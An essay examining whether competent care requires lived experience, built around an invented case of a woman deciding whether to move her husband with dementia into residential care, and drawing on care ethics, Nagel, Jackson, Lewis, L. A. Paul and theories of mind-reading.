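# Does competent care require having lived the experience being cared about?

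## What care, competence and lived experience mean here

Lived experience is first-hand experience of a situation such as bereavement, addiction, illness or caring for a sick relative. People in such situations often say that only someone who has been through it can help them. They may mean that an outsider's help is worse, or that it is harder to accept. These are different complaints, since a grieving person can turn away good help. Some people hold that good care requires the experience, some that a good enough model of the person can replace it, and some that shared experience matters mainly to the person receiving care.

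### A decision about residential care

Suppose a woman has looked after her husband, who has dementia, at home for years and is worn out. He has started leaving the gas on, but he wants to stay at home. She has to decide whether to move him into residential care. Three possible helpers are available to her. The first is a widower who once made the same choice about his wife. The second is a dementia nurse who has seen many families through the decision but never faced it herself. The third is a language model, an AI system trained on a vast amount of human writing, which has never been married. Surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have already used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

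The woman is invented, but her situation is common. *How people with dementia and their families decide about moving* (Lord, Livingston and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews with 13 family carers and seven people with dementia from London memory clinics, held around the time of this decision. Worries about safety, such as falls and gas cookers, most often prompted the decision. Many interviewees did not know which services existed or whom to ask, and nearly all worried about the cost. *Multiple Perspectives on What (If Any) Is an Optimal Time* (Samsi, Cole and Manthorpe, 2019) includes interviews with social workers, who put risk and safety first, and with family carers, who talked about stress, guilt and reaching a "tipping point".

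The woman needs information about fees and home care, which the nurse probably has and the language model may have. She also needs company in a decision she is likely to feel guilty about. It is fairly natural to think that only the widower can give her that company, but much less natural to think that only he can give her the information.

None of the three helpers has dementia, either. The widower has been in the wife's position, but her husband's good is at stake as well as hers. One man whom Lord and colleagues interviewed in a care home found it "rather humiliating frankly to be treated as incompetent". A helper who remembers the carer's side of a move into a care home might find it harder to see the man's side.

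### Care and competence

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2002) writes that to care for someone is to want that person's good for that person's sake. The last few words exclude cases where someone wants another person's good out of habit or on a whim, with no concern for the person. Darwall does not offer this as a strict definition. He thinks care is a real psychological state that we can recognise and refer to without defining it, and that it involves "a whole complex of emotions, sensitivities, and dispositions to attend". If a woman is miserable, someone who cares about her will be sad on her behalf, while someone who merely wanted her to do well would be disappointed.

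On that fuller description, it is doubtful from the start whether the language model can care. But not everyone thinks care requires emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes two definitions, by Diemut Bubeck and Daniel Engster, on which care means meeting people's needs and requires no affection. The two camps agree at least that care aims at someone's good, but they disagree about what has to motivate it.

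Darwall also separates a person's good from what she values. On his theory, what is good for her is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. Suppose the woman promised her husband that he would die at home, and values keeping that promise above her own health. She may be right to keep it, but she would still be giving up some of her own good. Darwall argues that if her good were simply whatever she valued, such self-sacrifice would be possible only through weakness of will.

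Darwall says that when we empathise with someone in a deep depression, we imagine how worthless she feels, but when we sympathise with her, she and her welfare seem important. So even if lived experience showed a helper exactly how the decision looks to the woman, the helper would still have to work out what would be good for her. In doing so, the helper risks what Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, calls paternalism, where care givers assume that they know better than care receivers what those receivers need.

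Joan Tronto is a political theorist, and her work supplies the other half of the definition. With Berenice Fisher she divides care into four phases, which Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, sets out with a quality that belongs to each:

- caring about, or noticing a need, which calls for attentiveness
- caring for, or taking responsibility for the need, which calls for responsibility
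- caregiving, the actual work, which calls for competence
- care-receiving, or finding out how the person responded and whether the need was met, which calls for responsiveness

Competence is how well the work of care is done. In Tronto's example, anyone whose job is to monitor a patient's blood pressure has to know how to do it, because good intentions are not enough.

Competent care combines Darwall's aim with Tronto's skill. It is help that aims at a person's good and reliably serves it. The word "reliably" excludes help that succeeds only by luck. For example, if the widower tells every carer he meets to do what he did, he will sometimes be right, but only by luck.

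Tronto also attributes these qualities to the practice of caring. In her example, working at a women's shelter makes staff attentive, so they notice signs of abuse in other places that most people would miss. She does not mention whether the workers were ever abused themselves. This is an illustration without data, but if she is right, the nurse's years on the job matter a good deal.

Some care ethicists think the definition should also require that the person helped recognises the help as care. Nel Noddings holds that a caring relation exists only if the person cared for recognises the caring, and Eva Kittay holds that actions which nobody takes up as care are not yet care. If they are right, a helper whom the woman rejects has by definition not cared for her, or not fully. Lived experience could then be necessary for care merely because she will not listen to anyone without it.

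Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, argues against making recognition a condition of care, because Noddings doesn't make clear what counts as recognising care and a yes-or-no test cuts short discussion of how good the care was. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, objects that Kittay's test does not reliably distinguish good care from bad. He prefers an objective standard that starts from Darwall and adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect.

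The dementia case seems to favour Bennett and Engster. The husband may never see a good care home as care, while his wife could feel well looked after by a helper who has given her the wrong information about fees. Tronto similarly says of patient surveys that satisfying people may not be the same as caring for them adequately. How the person feels about the help is better treated as separate from whether it works, though the first may affect the second.

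### The components of empathy

People who think that care requires lived experience often appeal to empathy, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports similar disagreement among non-researchers. In 2026 Davis and colleagues proposed keeping "empathy" as the name for a family of processes and using a common set of narrower terms for research claims.

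Three of their terms matter for the woman's helpers. Perspective taking is forming an internal model of what another person thinks or feels. Vicarious affect is feeling an emotion because you see someone else feel a similar one. Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for another person's welfare, with a wish to relieve their suffering. Many psychologists call it empathic concern.

Two terms from outside that list concern measurement. Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's guess at someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report, so it measures how well an attempt at perspective taking succeeded. Perceived empathy is how much the person being helped, or an outside judge, thinks the helper understands and cares. That opinion can be mistaken.

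A helper can have any of these without the others. The widower might share the woman's distress but misread its source, assuming guilt where she mostly feels relief. Or her story might just upset him again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* classes that reaction as personal distress, in which another person's trouble makes us feel bad but not feel bad for them. The nurse might judge the woman's state correctly and feel very little of it. She could still be concerned, because the same entry notes that a detached recognition of someone's need may be enough for sympathy. The language model could seem very empathic whatever is going on inside it.

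Some of the dispute about AI is over which of these should be called empathy. According to *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI*, longstanding models of empathy centre on the empathiser's embodied emotional experience, which AI lacks. The paper proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in different kinds of relationship. Under the older definition, a language model cannot have empathy, whatever experiments find. Researchers who use the narrower terms can study accuracy or concern directly, with less need to settle the definition of empathy first.

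### How similar the experience has to be

"Been through it" can be defined broadly or narrowly. If it means having suffered at all, nearly every adult qualifies, including the nurse, and among the three helpers the claim counts against only the language model. It could also mean having lost someone close, in which case the nurse would qualify if, say, her father had died. If it means this kind of loss, with a spouse who has dementia and a decision about residential care, the widower qualifies and the nurse does not. If it means this very loss, only the woman herself qualifies, since even her children are losing a father rather than a husband.

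If the experience is defined broadly, the claim that competent care requires having lived it is easy to accept, but it does little to help someone choose which human being to turn to. If the experience is defined very narrowly, the claim implies that nobody can help anybody. Anyone who makes the claim seriously presumably means something in between, and then has to explain which differences matter.

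Research on dementia gives some reason to think that fairly fine differences in experience matter. *How Do Spouses Experience Living Alone After Their Partner With Dementia Moves* (Pope, Gelling and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight studies of husbands and wives after the move, when they have lost a partner who is still alive. Researchers have called this "ambiguous loss" and "married widowhood", and some spouses say they cannot begin to grieve until the partner dies. Most bereaved people have not been through this. Pope and colleagues also cite evidence that spouses and adult children face different stresses, though they add that this difference has been studied too little.

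Guilt, however, appears on both sides of that line. Nine participants in *Experiences of moving an older parent into a care home*, a British interview study, described it, and for many it lasted months or years. Spouses interviewed for *Breaking Up and a New Beginning* also described guilt, and felt it more when their partner disliked the nursing home. A daughter who once moved her father into care would have some first-hand knowledge of the woman's guilt but none of her marriage. Whether the daughter has "been through it" therefore depends on whether the woman wants to talk about her guilt or her marriage.

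Even the widower's experience is only a loose match. His wife may have gone willingly, and he may have felt relief after the move, as some spouses do. He also now knows how his decision turned out, which may affect what he remembers. Reading one's own past feelings into someone else's situation is called projection. Noddings thought that a carer has to resist it, and a person with no similar past has less to project.

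It can be hard to say what shared experience contributes to care, as an anecdote in *The imperative of professional dementia care* (Carter, 2022) shows. Christine Bryden, an Australian campaigner who has dementia, was visiting a care facility when she met a woman who saw mice running along the wall. Bryden took her for a walk to find a cat that would chase them away, and the woman's anxiety eased. Both women had dementia, but Bryden was at an early stage, and nothing in the story suggests that she saw mice too. Perhaps having dementia made her readier to accept what the woman saw, but a good nurse without dementia might have done the same thing.

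Carter's main argument, that in a just society care by relatives would be the last resort, raises a different difficulty. Carers who give up often report failure and shame, as though professional care should always be the last resort. Whether or not Carter is right, the widower may understand the woman's guilt from the inside because he shares the belief that produces it, and so may never ask whether she deserves to feel guilty.

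### Four questions in one

Asking whether competent care requires lived experience means asking at least four things:

1. Does lived experience give a helper knowledge that is not available in other ways?
2. Does it give the helper a motive to help?
3. Does it improve results for the person helped?
4. Does it change how that person receives the help?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The answer about knowledge depends largely on whether people understand each other by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation (the simulation account) or by applying general knowledge of how minds work (the theory account). The widower may know how it feels to make the decision but know less than the nurse about what usually happens afterwards.

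His own loss may well be his motive for spending an evening with a stranger, but it could also leave him wanting her to choose as he did. Tronto uses the term parochialism for a related danger, that carers come to prefer the people who are closer to them. People who help because of shared experience may be slow to help anyone whose trouble is unfamiliar. The nurse does not need that motive, since looking after families like this one is her job.

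Results have to be tested in trials, such as those of peer support workers, whom services employ or train to help others by drawing on their own lived experience. In the woman's case, the relevant outcomes might be her health a year later and how well her husband has settled. The widower could achieve better results than the nurse without knowing more than she does. One wife in the interviews by Lord and colleagues valued talking to another carer because "I don't feel I've got to hold back". She was describing what she felt able to say, not how much the other carer knew. If the woman tells the widower something she would keep from the nurse, the extra information may improve his advice.

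That advantage comes from her believing that he has lived through the same thing. She might speak just as freely to a man who had made his story up.

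## The case that care needs the experience

People who say that only someone who has been through it can help seldom spell out why. The best argument for them seems to run like this:

1. To care well for someone, a helper needs to know what that person is going through.
2. Part of knowing what someone is going through is knowing what it is like for them.
3. Only someone who has had the experience can know what it is like.
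4. So only someone who has had the experience can care well for that person.

Knowing what an experience is like means knowing how it feels to the person who has it, which is different from knowing facts about it. The dementia nurse may know that many spouses feel guilty after their partner moves into residential care, and roughly how long the guilt lasts, without knowing what that guilt is like.

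The argument has a gap. A helper might need to know a lot about what someone is going through without needing to know what it is like. The conclusion follows only if good care requires that knowledge too. The philosophers whose work best supports the argument barely discuss whether it does, since they were writing about consciousness or how to make big decisions. They do defend the claim that only experience teaches what something is like. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, calls this claim the Experience Condition and finds the same thought in pop songs, including one by Smokey Robinson.

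### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats are mammals, so presumably there is something it is like to be a bat. But most bats find their way by sonar. They give off rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge distance, size, shape and texture about as well as we do by sight. No human sense works like this, and Nagel sees no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

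Nagel thinks we cannot imagine what it is like for a bat to be a bat, because imagination gets its material from our own experience, and adding to that experience or subtracting from it will not produce a bat's. If he imagined having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic, he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat behaves. We can form only a "schematic" idea of a bat's experience, for instance that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger.

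Nagel adds that the same problem exists between people. He says he cannot access the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably cannot access his.

Nagel's position is weaker than this argument needs, though it seems to support the widower's claim to be the right helper. Nagel says a point of view is a type that more than one individual can take up, and that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. In a footnote he calls the imagination "remarkably flexible" and places the distance between oneself and others on a continuum. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. So he requires similarity, which can come in degrees. A nurse who has been married, or has worried about an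 ageing parent, is much more like the woman than anyone is like a bat.

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal qualia*, wanted an argument that did not depend on how well people can imagine things. He describes a man called Fred who sees at least one colour that nobody else can see. We could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain, and everything about his behaviour, and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then transplant Fred's optical system into someone else, people would say that we were finally going to find out, so our earlier knowledge must have left something out.

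Frank Jackson's better-known example is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She knows all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thinks she will obviously learn something when she leaves the room and sees colours. He concludes that physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical, is false.

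The argument about care does not need that conclusion, only the judgement that Mary could not have known what seeing red was like while she was in the room. Kind (2018) reports in *What Imagination Teaches* that most of Jackson's opponents also accept this judgement, with Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett as notable exceptions.

Two of Jackson's remarks make it harder to use Mary in defence of lived experience. The first is that even after the transplant, we would know a property of Fred's experience but not what it is like to be Fred, because "We are not Fred". In the same way, the widower could know what a carer's guilt feels like without knowing what it is like to be this woman. Only she could know that, so it cannot sensibly be required of helpers.

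Jackson's other remark draws on David Hume's example that someone who has seen several shades of blue can work out what an unseen shade would look like. Jackson thinks Nagel's question about bats is similarly about how far we can extrapolate from familiar experiences, whereas Mary has no colours to start from. Most human helpers are not in Mary's position. The nurse has never had to move a husband into a care home, but she has presumably felt guilt, exhaustion and love, so she seems more like someone who is missing a shade of blue.

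### Lewis and Paul on what experience teaches

Mary could learn something without learning a new fact. Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. He was defending physicalism, since if Mary learns no new fact, the physical facts may be all the facts there are. But he agreed with Jackson about how people get this kind of knowledge. Kind quotes him calling experience "the best way or perhaps the only way" to get it, and adds that on his view only neurosurgery or magic could replace experience.

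On Lewis's account, the nurse could know every fact about the woman that the widower knows, but she would lack the skill of calling up the experience at will. Skills can fade, so a man who lost his wife thirty years ago and can no longer recall how it felt may have lost this one too. Lewis's abilities concern the experience itself, so being able to recognise guilt when you feel it again doesn't by itself mean you can recognise it in someone else.

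The philosopher L. A. Paul has done the most to apply Mary's case to ordinary life. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) discusses people who decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like for them. Paul argues that this is not a rational way to choose, whatever they decide.

To choose rationally, you estimate how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and then pick the option with the highest expected value. If the outcomes you care about are experiences, you have to know how good those experiences would be. A version of Mary with only an ordinary knowledge of science does not know whether seeing red will bring her joy or fear. Even if someone told her that it would be joy, she would not know what joy while seeing red was like, so she could not say how good it would be. Paul thinks that people without children are in the same position.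 They have never seen and touched a newborn child of their own, or gone through the exhaustion and strong emotion that come with one, and nothing else in their lives is similar enough for them to judge from it what having a child would be like.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is only epistemically transformative. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, Paul holds that hearing "It smells like dead rats" does not tell you what durian tastes like or how much you will value the taste.

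Other philosophers have extended the idea to situations where people usually need care. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, trace such experiences to the vulnerability, dependence and affliction that come with being human, and their chapter *Suffering as Transformative Experience* (2019) treats many kinds of suffering in the same way. Victoria Paul (2025), in *Chronic illness as transformative activity*, reports the argument that illness meets both of L. A. Paul's criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes watching a loved one slowly fade away and the death of someone close. According to the entry, nobody can predict how such a death will feel, even when they expect it. Carel and Kidd also point out that many of these changes build up gradually. Gradual change fits years of looking after someone with dementia better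 than the example of Mary leaving her room does.

If all this is right, the woman is in something like Mary's position. She has not yet lived apart from her husband, so she cannot know what it will be like. The widower at least knows what it was like for him, which gives him something to offer that the nurse does not have. But Paul's second kind of transformation makes the widower's advice harder to use. If the move changed what he cares about, he now judges it by preferences that the woman does not have and may never acquire.

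### How new an experience has to be

Many philosophers think Paul overstates how inaccessible these experiences are to people who haven't had them. Randell's *Familiar transformative experiences* lists six who argue that people can imagine them in advance. Others say that people have usually had a similar enough experience already. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about what being a parent is like, and Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting and raising a cat. Nate Sharadin starts from facts that everyone knows about parenthood, such as the lack of sleep and money, and plenty of people without children know what those are like.

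Paul replies to Harman that looking after the sibling may have taught her what parenthood is like, in which case having a child would not have been transformative for her. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for lived experience. If anyone who understands an experience without having had it can be said to have had a similar enough one, the claim that only experience teaches what something is like is hard to refute. The claim also no longer favours the widower, since the nurse may have had a similar enough experience too, and nobody could tell from their life histories alone which of them understood the woman.

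It is also unclear when an experience counts as new. Kind describes a seasoned climber who has scaled Half Dome in Yosemite, Mount Whitney and Kilimanjaro, and is about to attempt Everest. Climbers often say that Everest changes your life in ways you cannot understand beforehand. But this climber has already done dangerous, exhausting and very high climbs. Everest is a new kind of experience only if "climbing Everest" is a kind of its own, and by that standard every strawberry you eat is a new kind of experience too. The same problem arises for someone who has lost a father to dementia and then loses a husband to it.

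Sarah Moss defends Paul in a way that does not depend on any of this, and the encyclopedia illustrates her defence with childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who will decline one, or has not ruled out declining one, cannot conclude that she has an even chance of a miraculous experience. A nurse who tells the woman that most spouses feel relief within a year has the same difficulty, because the woman may belong to a group for whom that is false, and perhaps neither of them knows which group that is. This is a fair warning about averages, and it applies more strongly to the widower, who has only his own case to go on.

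The most natural response is that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues, against most philosophers, that he still had some knowledge of what it is like to taste it. On this view, such knowledge ranges from exact to approximate. Cath also argues that we can have partial knowledge of experiences we have not had, including those of people whose lives are very different from ours. The examples seem to me to support this.

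 Experience is then the surest way to find out what something is like, and having had a related experience is often the next best.

### The simulation account

Knowing what your own experiences are like helps you with other people only if you use that knowledge to understand them. The simulation account holds that we do this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a game of chess. To work out your opponent's next move, you:

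1. switch places with her in imagination, taking on her beliefs and goals as a pretence
2. feed these into your own decision-making and let it run "off-line", so that it produces a decision without making you act on it
3. attribute that decision to her

Simulation needs much less general knowledge about minds than the rival theory account does. We don't need to store information about what makes people tick because, in the entry's words, "we just do the ticking for them". Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version of the simulation account in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its most influential defender. Goldman treats the account as a theory in cognitive science, to be tested by experiment, while Heal thinks philosophers can show without experiments that simulation must play a substantial part in how we understand each other.

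The nurse could simulate the woman in the same way. She would pretend that she had a husband who kept leaving the gas on and that she had promised he could stay at home, let her own mind react, and attribute the reaction to the woman. She could go wrong by leaving out something important, such as what the marriage had been like, or by letting her own attitudes into the pretence. The widower has more relevant experience to draw on, but also more attitudes of his own to keep out. Neither of them needs to care about the woman to do this, since a chess player simulates an opponent to beat her.

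Simulation seems to require past feelings to draw on, because it is harder to pretend to feel something than to pretend to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy observes that anyone can pretend to believe that the earth is flat, even if they have never believed it. A person who had never felt afraid could not simulate someone else's fear in this way. They could know that the other person was afraid, but might not know what the fear meant for that person.

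That argument supports a need to have lived the parts of an experience, but not the whole. The same entry says that when we try to understand other people, we rarely care about simple sensations like seeing red. We want to know about long, complicated experiences, such as being a parent or a soldier at war, which include both simpler experiences and beliefs. Monika Betzler and Simon Keller argue that to share your outrage at someone, I have to re-create your belief that he was rude to you. The woman's guilt likewise depends on her belief that she is breaking a promise, and the nurse can imagine having that belief and combine it with guilt she has felt about something else. Paul could object that the combination may feel different from anything the parts would lead you to expect, as with joy while seeing red. The nurse's simulation may therefore be rough, but it only has to resemble the woman's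 guilt in the respects that matter.

Someone could also conceivably reach the right answer without simulation. The encyclopedia's entry on simulation describes an imaginary "Super-Reasoner" called Rosanna, who forms a mental picture of a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision. An ordinary person would form the picture by reusing the machinery they see with. Rosanna ends up with the same picture without simulating anyone. The example doesn't show whether a real helper could do this with grief.

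Even people who have had an experience may not imagine it accurately. Langland-Hassan argues in *Imagining Experiences* that what many philosophers take for a special way of thinking about experiences is often a way of misconstruing them. Picturing a beach ball and imagining the experience of seeing one involve the same mental image, so we can easily mistake features of the ball for features of the experience. If Langland-Hassan is right, the widower's vivid memory of his wife's room on the first day may give the woman a better idea of the room than of how he felt in it.

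### Mirror neurons

The discovery of mirror neurons encouraged simulation theorists. The term refers to an overlap between the brain areas active when we watch someone do something and those active when we do it ourselves. Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed a link with simulation in 1998. Researchers have also found a similar overlap between recognising an emotion in someone's face and feeling that emotion, which could suggest that we understand other people's feelings by having a copy of them.

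Critics such as Gergely Csibra and Gregory Hickok reply that the overlap may come after the understanding instead of producing it, and that an observer's brain never fully mirrors the other person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neuroscientist Jean Decety argues that when we watch someone in pain, our brain responds to the pain as a sign of danger and something to avoid, not to how it feels. The response also depends on how close we feel to the person and whether we think the pain is a just punishment or a necessary part of medical treatment.

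Mirror neurons might help the widower see that the woman is sad, but they would help the nurse just as much, since she has been sad too. They have little to do with whether he understands the woman's decision better than the nurse does, because working out someone's reasons involves other brain areas. People born unable to feel pain offer a more direct test of whether recognising a feeling requires having had it.

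### What people learn by living with a condition

A more practical version of the argument concerns what people learn by living with something for a long time. A carer of several years may know what time of day her husband gets most confused, which relatives will offer to help and then not turn up, and how a letter about fees reads after a night without sleep. Standpoint theorists, whose views grew out of feminist philosophy, similarly argue that people who live under a social disadvantage are well placed to see things about it that others miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience notes that it is generally very hard to explain to an outsider what belonging to a social group is like. Elizabeth Barnes gives the example of Pip in *Great Expectations*, who could not have explained to his younger self what it is like to rise in society.

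Much of what people learn in this way is ordinary fact, though. A wheelchair user notices which entrances have a step when others walk over it, but anyone can know this once she has told them. People with lived experience may learn such facts long before others do, but this does not show that nobody else can learn as much.

Disability is probably where outsiders have the most trouble. Disabled people often say that doctors and strangers assume their lives are worse than they are, and there is some philosophical reason to expect that mistake. A sighted person who shuts her eyes to imagine being blind is repeating Nagel's attempt to imagine being a bat. She learns what it would be like to lose her sight that minute, with a sighted person's habits, but not what it is like to have years of practice at living without sight or to have built a life around other things. If she assumes that a blind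 man feels the same dismay, she may be wrong about him.

Switching to general knowledge would not necessarily help her. Barnes points out that "brave inspiration" is a readily available way for disabled people to think of themselves, while "thriving person in an unconventional body" is not. Someone who relies on what everybody supposedly knows about disability is therefore drawing on ideas that hardly include the thriving person.

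One could answer that it is the blind man who is mistaken, because he has got used to his situation and lowered his standards. Paul's idea of personal transformation is compatible with that, since an experience that changes your preferences also changes what you will call a good life. It is equally compatible with his having discovered goods that she knows nothing about. In either case, she has only imagined the life he is living, so she would need a strong reason to prefer her own estimate of it.

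If a doctor wrongly assumes that a blind patient does not enjoy his life, the obvious remedy is to ask him. He can tell her that he does, and if she believes him, she is no longer mistaken, even though she still does not know what being blind is like for him.

But she does have to believe him. Nomy Arpaly argues that people overestimate how well they can imagine things, and that this confidence stops them from accepting what others tell them. Her example is a depressed person whose family will not believe how bad it is. Prejudice can also lead listeners to give someone's word less credit than it deserves, which philosophers call testimonial injustice. A relative who has had depression might be readier to believe such a report, or less ready if his own depression lifted after a few weeks and he expects everyone else's to do the same.

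### The weakest premise

A good helper seems to need some knowledge of what the person is going through, since a helper who knew nothing about it could help only by luck. How much the helper needs to know depends on the kind of help. For example, someone explaining care home fees needs to know something about the person's finances but very little about their feelings.

The claim that only experience teaches what something is like is convincing for people who have nothing similar to draw on, such as Mary with colours or sighted people imagining lifelong blindness. It is much less convincing for grief, guilt and exhaustion, because most adults have had some of the experiences that make them up. Of the woman's helpers, the language model is most like Mary, because it has a great deal of written information about loss and may never have felt anything. Nagel thought that one could describe a robot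 as having all the right functional states even if it experienced nothing, but he added that such a robot might be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that good care requires knowing what the experience is like. Mary could run an excellent eye clinic without leaving her room, diagnosing colour blindness, predicting which signs her patients would misread and telling them what to do about it. In his 1982 paper, Jackson argued that the felt qualities of experience may have no effect on the physical world, so that the hurtfulness of a pain is not what makes someone say "It hurts". If so, a helper with all the physical facts could predict everything a patient would do without knowing how the pain felt.

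A defender of lived experience can reply, surely rightly, that how a pain feels matters to the patient's good, regardless of its effects. But the helper usually needs to know how bad the pain is and what makes it worse, and patients can report both. Paul's argument that Mary cannot know the value of seeing red is about someone choosing an experience for herself, which the nurse is not doing. The nurse also rarely needs an exact value. If the woman says she dreads the first night alone far more than the fees, the nurse knows enough to ask who could stay with her that night.

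The assumption is more plausible when helping means keeping someone company and finding the right thing to say. A helper who says "at least he's safe now" may mean it kindly but make the woman feel she has no right to be upset. The widower might know better because someone once said it to him, and the nurse might because she has said it to other families and seen how they took it.

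## The case that a good model of the person is enough

The nurse has watched many families react to well-meant remarks, and she can use what she saw in place of personal experience. She has a model of the people she helps, meaning a set of expectations about what they believe, feel and want, and how they will probably react. Some people think a helper with a good enough model can care well for someone without having been through anything similar. The helper could build the model from training, books and other families, then adjust it by listening to the person in front of her.

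### The theory account

The theory account of how we understand other people suits this position best. Scientists explain what they can observe by appealing to things they can't, such as electrons. On the theory account, we treat beliefs and feelings in much the same way. Suppose the woman changes the subject whenever someone mentions the care home. The nurse would then:

1. notice what the woman does and when she does it
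2. bring in general knowledge about minds, for instance that people avoid topics that make them feel guilty
3. infer the explanation that fits best, perhaps that the woman feels guilty about her promise
4. predict how she will react next, and revise the explanation if she reacts differently or objects that she is only worried about money

Early defenders thought that people apply psychological laws to each other much as a physicist applies the theory of gravity. Spaulding's *Cognitive Empathy* explains that most defenders now mean something looser, which can include rules of thumb and background assumptions. In Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith's version, we all share one core model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires lead to action, and we fill it in with what we know about institutions, social roles and a particular person's history. The nurse's training would help with the institutions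 and roles, and the woman could tell her the history.

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children have a naive theory of minds and revise it as they grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes a 1983 test of whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. Children aged four to six did, and three-year-olds did not. The older children may have improved their theory, or an inborn mechanism may have matured, as other psychologists proposed. A later study found signs of the same understanding at 15 months. On Gopnik's approach, children may also learn to attribute mental states to themselves the same way they do to other people. If so, the widower's view of what he felt when his wife moved is also an interpretation, and he could have got it wrong.

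The theory account does not by itself show that helpers can do without lived experience. Some of the general knowledge in step 2 may come from the helper's own life. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk argues that other people's behaviour is not enough evidence even for believing that they have minds, unless we add what we know from our own case. The four steps explain how the nurse could work out that the woman feels guilty, but not whether a nurse who had never felt guilty could fully understand that conclusion.

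### Why most philosophers combine the two accounts

Few philosophers now think that we rely only on theory or only on simulation. Pure theorising would be very slow, because the nurse would have to choose among many principles, check whether anything interfered with them, and repeat this for the husband and the children, whose reactions depend on each other's.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out a different problem with pure simulation, which is that indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires could produce the same behaviour. The widower can imagine changing the subject because he felt guilty, because he was tired or because the nurse had annoyed him. He can't tell by imagination alone which reason was the woman's, so he also needs some general knowledge or some knowledge of her.

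According to Spaulding, the consensus is that people sometimes theorise and sometimes simulate, and the debate is now about when they do each. Her main example is Edward Snowden, who gave journalists thousands of classified documents about American surveillance in 2013. You can try to understand him by imagining that you discovered the same programmes and faced the same choice. But this will work only if you share his values, rank privacy and safety as he does, and feel the same about risk. If you don't, you will do better to learn about the surveillance agency, the law on whistleblowers and the psychology of people who endanger themselves for a cause.

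Theorising about another person works whether or not you resemble them, but it takes more effort. Psychologists have found that people tend to project their own thoughts and feelings onto those who seem similar to them. When they overestimate the similarity, they wrongly assume the other person knows what they know or shares their opinions. People search for information more carefully when a lot depends on the answer or when someone will hold them responsible for it.

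Because the widower and the woman have something obvious and important in common, he is likely to simulate. If he would put his own health first and she would put her promise first, he will misjudge her, and simulating won't reveal the mistake. The nurse knows she hasn't been in the woman's position, so she has a reason to ask. These are only tendencies, since a thoughtful widower may also ask questions and an experienced nurse may stop asking.

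Spaulding adds that people read others in self-serving ways, to reduce their own anxiety, protect their self-esteem or confirm their view of the world. A widower who needs to believe he was right to move his wife may hear agreement in whatever the woman says. A nurse who is proud of the local care home could do the same.

### Building unfamiliar experiences out of familiar ones

Paul and Lewis could accept all this and still say that the nurse's model leaves out what the woman's situation is like. Kind replies that imagination can often supply it. If you have hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis, you can work out roughly what hiking to one would be like. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. You start from experiences you have had, then add, remove and change parts until you have imagined one you have not had.

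Kind's main example is parental love, which Paul thinks people cannot know before they become parents. Someone without children may still have loved her own parents, a brother, a partner and a dog. Kind gives no step-by-step method for getting from these to parental love, but the person might start with the protectiveness she feels towards a dog that depends on her for everything. She could add the sense, familiar from loving her brother, that nothing the other person does could end the relationship. She could then remove the expectation, familiar from loving her partner, that the other person will look after her in return. Finally, she could imagine this love being stronger and continuing through months of broken sleep.

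Many people would get this wrong, but Kind thinks their mistakes show only that they are poor at imagining, a skill few people practise. She admits she hardly tried to imagine parental love before she had children. Her son, by contrast, tried a trick serve in table tennis hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before he could do it about one time in three. A few people at her talks said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love beforehand and had got it more or less right. Their reports are weak evidence, since parents may misremember what they imagined.

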